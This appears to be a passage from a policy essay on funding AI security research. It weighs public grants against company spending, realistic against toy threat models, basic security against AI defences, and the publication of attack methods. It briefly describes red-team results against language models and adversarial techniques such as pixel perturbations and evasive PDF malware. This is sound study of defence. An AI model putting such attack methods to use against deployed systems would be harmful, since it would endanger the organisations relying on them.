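| LASR | £8.22m at launch | AI security research for the UK | Current budget unclear |
| Challenge Fund | £5m at launch | Small grants on AI security and safety | Current budget unclear |
| ELSA | Total unclear | A European network of research centres | Current budget unclear |

These figures can't be added up to give total public spending on AI security, because some cover one year or one contractor and others a whole programme. They also don't measure the losses that the research prevented. For example, TrojAI's detectors did poorly on some kinds of model, but a company that reads the results can avoid relying on a scanner that doesn't work. A funder that counted only successful defences would miss this benefit.

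### Companies already spend a great deal

AI developers now employ many of the field's best researchers, including some of those who broke the 12 language model defences, so public grants could replace work that companies would have done anyway. If a government gave out £10m and companies then cut their own research by £4m, total research spending would rise by only £6m. Each pound of that increase would have to produce about £1.67 of benefits for the grants to break even.

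Private research mostly protects the products of the company that pays for it, and the company decides what to publish. Even then, it doesn't protect all of them. Nvidia could easily afford more security research, but one of its models did very badly in Gray Swan's tests. Buyers of that model would gain more from published test results than from another grant to a developer.

Another argument is that security research has to come early. Herpig (2019), in *Securing Artificial Intelligence*, warned that machine learning might spread so widely that nobody could secure it afterwards, as had happened with internet-connected devices. By 2026 it is too late to apply this advice to image classifiers or chatbots, but it is still useful for agents, because many companies have not yet decided what their agents may do.

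Funders should ask applicants why no company would pay for the work, and reject those who have no good answer. Grants should require public results and freely usable tools, except where publication would be dangerous. If one company would gain much more than the others, it should pay part of the cost. Academics often can't test commercial models properly, so a grant can be more useful if it comes with an agreement on access to those models.

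### Much past research was unrealistic

Much of the research assumes that an attacker can change individual pixels, which Musser and colleagues think may be unrealistic. McDaniel and colleagues call the choice of realistic threat models one of the field's most controversial questions. They also complain that researchers treat all attacks as equally serious. More public funding awarded on the same basis would probably produce more of the same research.

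Attacks can be harder to carry out in practice than in theory. The National Academies' *Implications of Artificial Intelligence for Cybersecurity* (2019) includes an example from Wenke Lee of the Georgia Institute of Technology. Changing a few pixels can make a model mistake a truck for a dog, but ordinary image compression can remove such changes. Lee's example is somewhat optimistic, since an attacker who knows about the compression can look for changes that survive it. Still, it shows why researchers should test a whole system rather than a model alone.

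Yevgeniy Vorobeychik, then at Washington University, described a good way to check whether research on simplified attacks is useful. His team studied software that detects malicious PDF files. In the simplified attack, the attacker could change the detector's measurements of a file, such as its size, in any way, even to values that no working file would have. In the realistic attacks, the attacker had to change the file itself and keep it harmful. One of these attacks adds innocent-looking content in a place that PDF readers ignore. The team trained some detectors against the simplified attack and others against a realistic one, then tested how well each resisted realistic attacks.

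Grants could require the same comparison. A researcher who wanted to study pixel changes on identity cards would first have to name an organisation with that problem. Before receiving the second half of the grant, the researcher would have to show that any proposed defence also worked against forged and badly photographed cards. A security practitioner should help choose the attacks and be paid for that work.

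Some money should still go to narrow problems with no immediate use, because Rando and colleagues are right that progress is easier to measure on them. A funder might reserve a fifth of its budget for such work and judge it by whether the results hold up when others try to break them. Applicants for that money shouldn't have to present a toy problem as a realistic threat.

### Basic security may be a better buy

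This objection is correct for many companies. Suppose Calderbrook could spend £100,000 a year on stronger staff logins and cut the chance of the £20m leak by three percentage points. It would avoid £600,000 of expected losses, or £6 for each pound spent, compared with £2 for the £1m defence in the earlier example.

The bank should buy the stronger logins first, but another £100,000 spent on them might reduce the risk by only a further 0.3 points, which is worth £60,000. The AI defence is then the better purchase. Stronger logins also do nothing about a stranger's e-mail or a forged identity card, since neither attack requires a password.

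The objection is weaker against public research. Companies can already buy strong login systems, and if they don't, the remedy is usually to require them to or to make them bear more of the losses. But nobody can yet buy a reliable method of testing an agent against future attacks. A government choosing between promoting known controls and funding research should compare the cost of getting more companies to use those controls with the expected value of new knowledge, which is much harder to estimate.

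Anderson's analysis of software bugs is also a warning about which AI research to fund. He imagines a program with a million bugs, each taking a billion hours of testing to find on average. An attacker who tests for 1,000 hours a year should find one bug. A defender who tests for ten million hours should find about 10,000, but there is only about a 1% chance that the attacker's bug is among them. (Anderson gives 100,000 bugs and 10%, which would require 100 million hours.) Paying people to find more individual flaws is therefore a poor way to protect a large system.

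Defenders do better by removing a whole class of bugs at once, or by making the security-critical part of the system small enough to check completely. For AI, this favours research on permissions, separation and safe defaults over collecting more hostile prompts. Some attack research is still needed to test whether those designs work.

Funders can make it a condition of their grants that researchers compare a proposed defence with simpler measures at the same total cost. An applicant who proposes a robust classifier, for instance, should compare it with a limit on attempts and a check against official records. If the simpler measures do better, the researcher should publish that result and the funder should stop paying for the classifier. A first grant of perhaps £100,000 could pay for the comparison before anyone commits £2m.

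### Published attacks can help criminals

Criminals can use the results of attack research, a risk that most research doesn't have. MeriTalk reports that GARD's manager defended openness by comparing the field with cryptography, where technology improved because researchers let others try to break it. The comparison is only partly convincing, because people can usually replace a broken encryption method, but the owner of an image classifier may have no version that resists the attack.

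Whether to publish an attack method depends on how many defenders can act and how soon attackers would find the method anyway. Suppose 100 companies have the same flaw, an attack would cost each of them £100,000, and criminals have a 30% chance of finding the method on their own within a year. If the researcher stays silent, the expected loss is £3m. If the researcher publishes and 80 companies protect themselves, criminals can attack the other 20 and the loss is £2m. If only half can protect themselves, the loss rises to £5m. In this example, publication is better only if more than 70% of the companies protect themselves.

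A private warning before publication would improve those odds. Grants should set disclosure terms before the research begins, including who will warn affected companies, how long those companies will have before publication and who may see working attack code. Researchers should also have to publish eventually, because other researchers need enough detail to check the work, and a company shouldn't be able to hide a flaw by never fixing it.

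The choice of funder matters too. Anderson describes an intelligence agency that discovers a flaw in widely used software. The agency could report the flaw, which would protect its own citizens, or keep it secret, use it to spy on people abroad and take credit for the results. Military and intelligence agencies funded GARD, SABER and TrojAI. When such an agency funds attacks on commercial AI, a civilian body should decide whether to disclose the flaws. If it keeps a flaw secret, it should have to review that decision every few months.
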